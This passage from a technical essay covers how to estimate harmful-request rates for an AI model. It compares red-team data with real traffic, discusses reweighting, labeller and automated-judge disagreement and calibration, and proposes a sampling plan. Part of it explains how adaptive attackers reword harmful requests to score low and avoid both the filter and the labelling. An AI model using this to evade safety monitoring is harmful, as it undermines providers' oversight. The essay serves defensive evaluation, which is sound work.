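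|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 13 | 0.02 |
| Crime and malicious use | 564 | 54 | 0.1 |
| Medical and wellness | 139 | 124 | 1.1 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 954 | 57 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 426 | 507 |

If an analyst weighted the red-team dialogues to match the topics of the dialogues that users flagged in real use, the effective sample size over all 20 clusters would be about 39, and a single red-team dialogue would receive 13% of the total weight. The flagged dialogues are not a random sample of traffic, and the clusters may partly reflect differences in style, so these figures do not describe traffic as a whole. But Weidinger and colleagues found that none of the three red-team sets they examined fully overlapped with the problems that users had flagged.

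An analyst also has to estimate the density ratios, and the largest ones depend on the fewest cases. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the earlier work assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly. The paper develops methods for estimating ratios without such a limit. These methods cannot help with a kind of request that never appears in the evaluation data, because there are no labels to reweight.

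### Two assumptions that work against each other

The guarantee therefore depends on two assumptions: every kind of request in real use appears in the evaluation data, and each kind has the same rate of harm in both. A provider can make either assumption more plausible by changing what counts as a kind of request, but this usually makes the other less plausible.

If a kind is defined by the exact text of a request, and labellers judge only that text and follow one rule, requests of that kind get the same label wherever they come from. The kind's rate of harm is therefore the same in red-team data and in real use, but almost no real request will match a red-team attempt word for word.

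Suppose instead that a kind is defined by topic. Red teamers and users both ask about chemistry, so the evaluation data cover the topic. But 90% of the red team's chemistry requests may be harmful, compared with 0.5% of users' chemistry requests, which mostly come from students doing homework. Even with the correct weight on each topic, we would then estimate that 90% of users' chemistry requests are harmful.

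More detailed features, such as a language model's numerical summary of each request, fall between these extremes. The provider needs no labels to check how well they cover real traffic, but it has to label some real requests to check whether the rate of harm stays the same.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) considers populations in which the rates also change. The auditors must then include density ratios for each combination of features and outcome. A provider would therefore need to know how much more or less common harmful chemistry requests are in real use than in the red-team data, and the same for harmless ones, but these numbers would already give it the rate it wants to estimate.

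### When labels mean different things

A change in labelling has the same effect on the forecast as a change in the rate of harm. Suppose 2% of ordinary requests are borderline, and the labellers of the evaluation data count half of them as harmful while the provider's own rule counts none. The forecast then rises by one percentage point. If the base rate is 0.1%, the forecast is 1.1%, or 11 times the correct figure, and no density ratio can correct this error.

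Disagreement of this kind is common. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attempts again. Agreement between the reviewers and the original workers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original workers raised it to 0.55. Weidinger and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.5 on a similar scale, even though their raters had a written policy. Some of the disagreement depended on who was rating. Raters from the group that a dialogue targeted found a violation of the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters.

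Automated judges disagree too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They applied eight automated judges from these papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two language models. One of the researchers also labelled the responses using a written rule.

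| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 could appear to be the safer model under the HarmBench classifier and the less safe one under OpenAI Moderation, but only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Results also depended on the scoring cutoff. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

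Two judges can flag similar numbers of responses and still disagree about which ones are harmful. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 of the 1,040 responses and the human labelled 48 as harmful, but only 13 responses were in both sets. Some other disagreements arise because judges define success differently. One may measure whether the model complied with the request, and another whether the result could plausibly hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state which definition they use and check the judge on a small human-labelled sample.

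Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a measurement problem. They argue that each attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if those probabilities are comparable and the data measure them well. They liken a careless comparison to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

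For the same reason, if 0.1% of real requests are harmful and red teamers succeed 35% of the time, we can't conclude that 0.035% of real requests will draw a harmful response. The 35% reflects the red team's goals and persistence, and users may differ in both.

### Using red-team attempts as the only positive examples

A provider may have a set of harmful examples and a large amount of unlabelled traffic, but no labelled harmless requests. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to measure multicalibration error from such data. For a cell with score v, in their positive-unlabelled method,

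bias = (base rate × share of harmful examples in the cell) − (share of traffic in the cell × v)

The first term is the share of all requests that are harmful and in the cell, and the second is the share that the scores predict. If a cell with a score of 0.10 contains 20% of the harmful examples and 0.15% of traffic, then at a base rate of 0.1% the bias is 0.00020 − 0.00015 = 0.00005. The true rate in the cell is 13%, so the score is too low. At a base rate of 0.05%, the true rate would be 6.7%, and the same score would be too high.

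The method therefore needs the base rate from somewhere else. The biases of all the cells add up to the base rate minus the average score, so their total only compares the scores with a number the provider supplied. When the base rate is known, the method's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples and grows only slowly with the number of groups and bins. In experiments, Futami and Ishida found that its estimates could track those from full labels.

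The harmful examples must also be a random sample of the harmful requests in real use. The provider can get such a sample by drawing from its own traffic at random and picking out the harmful requests. Red-team attempts are not a random sample, because they over-represent the kinds of requests the testers thought of.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these methods assume that real use stays the same long enough to measure it, but some users will change their requests in response to the provider's filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives 100,000 requests a month a score of 0.01, so 1% of them are harmful. The provider starts to block requests that score above 0.50, and users reword 1,000 harmful requests until they also score 0.01. Now 101,000 requests have that score, and 2,000 of them are harmful. The true rate has nearly doubled, to about 2%, although the predictor has not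 changed.

Red-team data from before the change would not reveal this. Either the new wording has features that the data do not cover, or its features look like those of ordinary requests and the rate of harm for that kind of request has changed. In both cases, one of the two assumptions behind the density-ratio guarantee fails.

Online methods do not need these assumptions, because their guarantees hold even when an adversary chooses the requests. But the provider must keep obtaining true labels for live requests. It can label a random fraction of its traffic and update the scores only on those requests, as long as users cannot predict which requests it will label. If it labelled only high-scoring requests, attackers who kept their scores low could avoid both the filter and the labelling needed to correct those scores.

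Labelling also limits how fast the provider can respond. A provider that labels 1,000 requests a day needs eight days to collect the roughly 8,000 labels required for an average error of 0.05, while attackers may change their wording in an afternoon. The guarantee covers only the average error over the whole period. If the error is 0.50 for one week and zero for the rest of a 90-day quarter, the average is below 0.04. Even perfect past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy next month, because attackers may try something new.

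### A plan that joins both kinds of data

A provider can avoid most of these problems by adding random real requests to its evaluation data. If they make up a share λ of the combined data, no kind of request can be more than 1/λ times as common in real use as in the data. With 10,000 red-team attempts and 30,000 random requests, λ is 0.75 and W is at most 1.33, however the red team chose its attempts. The provider should also record where each request came from, so that real requests are one of the groups on which the scores have to be right. Differences between red teamers and users then can't distort the rate.

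Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a month, of which 0.1% are harmful, though it does not know this. It can pay for 50,000 labels and proceeds as follows:

1. It writes down what it wants to estimate: the share of all requests in a given month that are harmful under a written rule. Labellers apply this rule to every request without knowing its source.
2. It collects 10,000 red-team attempts and labels both the requests and the responses. It uses them to find failures and to train the score, then fixes the score.
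3. It labels 30,000 random requests from the month's traffic.
4. It labels another 8,000 random requests from the 1% of traffic with the highest scores.
5. It has other people label 2,000 of the real requests again, including all those that were marked harmful.

Assume that the top 1% by score contains 80% of the harmful requests, so that 8% of the requests there are harmful. The plan would then support these claims:

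| Claim | Evidence | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request rate for the month | 30,000 random requests | About 30 harmful cases; 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.14% |
| The same rate, more precisely | Both samples of real requests | Typical error of 0.009 points instead of 0.018 |
| Rate of harm in the top 1% by score | 8,000 requests from the top 1% | 8%, give or take 0.6 points |
| The same for a group with 5% of those requests | About 400 of the 8,000 | 8%, give or take 2.7 points |
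| Rate in a group with 1% of all traffic | About 300 random requests | Probably no harmful cases, so a rate of up to 1% is possible |
| The model can fail in a particular way | Red-team attempts | One confirmed failure is enough |
| Attack success rate | Red-team attempts | Valid for the stated goals, conditions and judge |

The red-team attempts affect the estimated rate only through the score, which determines where the provider looks for harm. If they caused the score to miss some kinds of harm, the top 1% would contain fewer of the harmful requests, and the estimate would be less precise but not biased. As in the earlier example of oversampling, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harmful requests outside the top 1%, because the random sample should contain only about six of them.

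The second round of labels mainly protects against false alarms. It includes about 1,330 requests that the first labellers labelled harmless. Even if the second labellers agree on every one, up to 0.23% of such requests could still be harmful under the rule, which is more than twice the base rate. The provider should therefore report its estimate as the rate that its labellers find. It could test the labellers by secretly adding requests whose correct labels it knows.

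Repeating steps 3 to 5 each month shows whether the rate is changing. The provider tests the current score on each new sample before using any of that sample's labels to correct the score. If the provider expects 30 harmful cases in the random sample and investigates when it finds 42 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one month in 50. The check would almost always detect a doubling of the rate, and would detect a 50% increase about 70% of the time. It would miss most changes in a group with 1% of traffic, where even a tenfold increase would produce only about three harmful cases.
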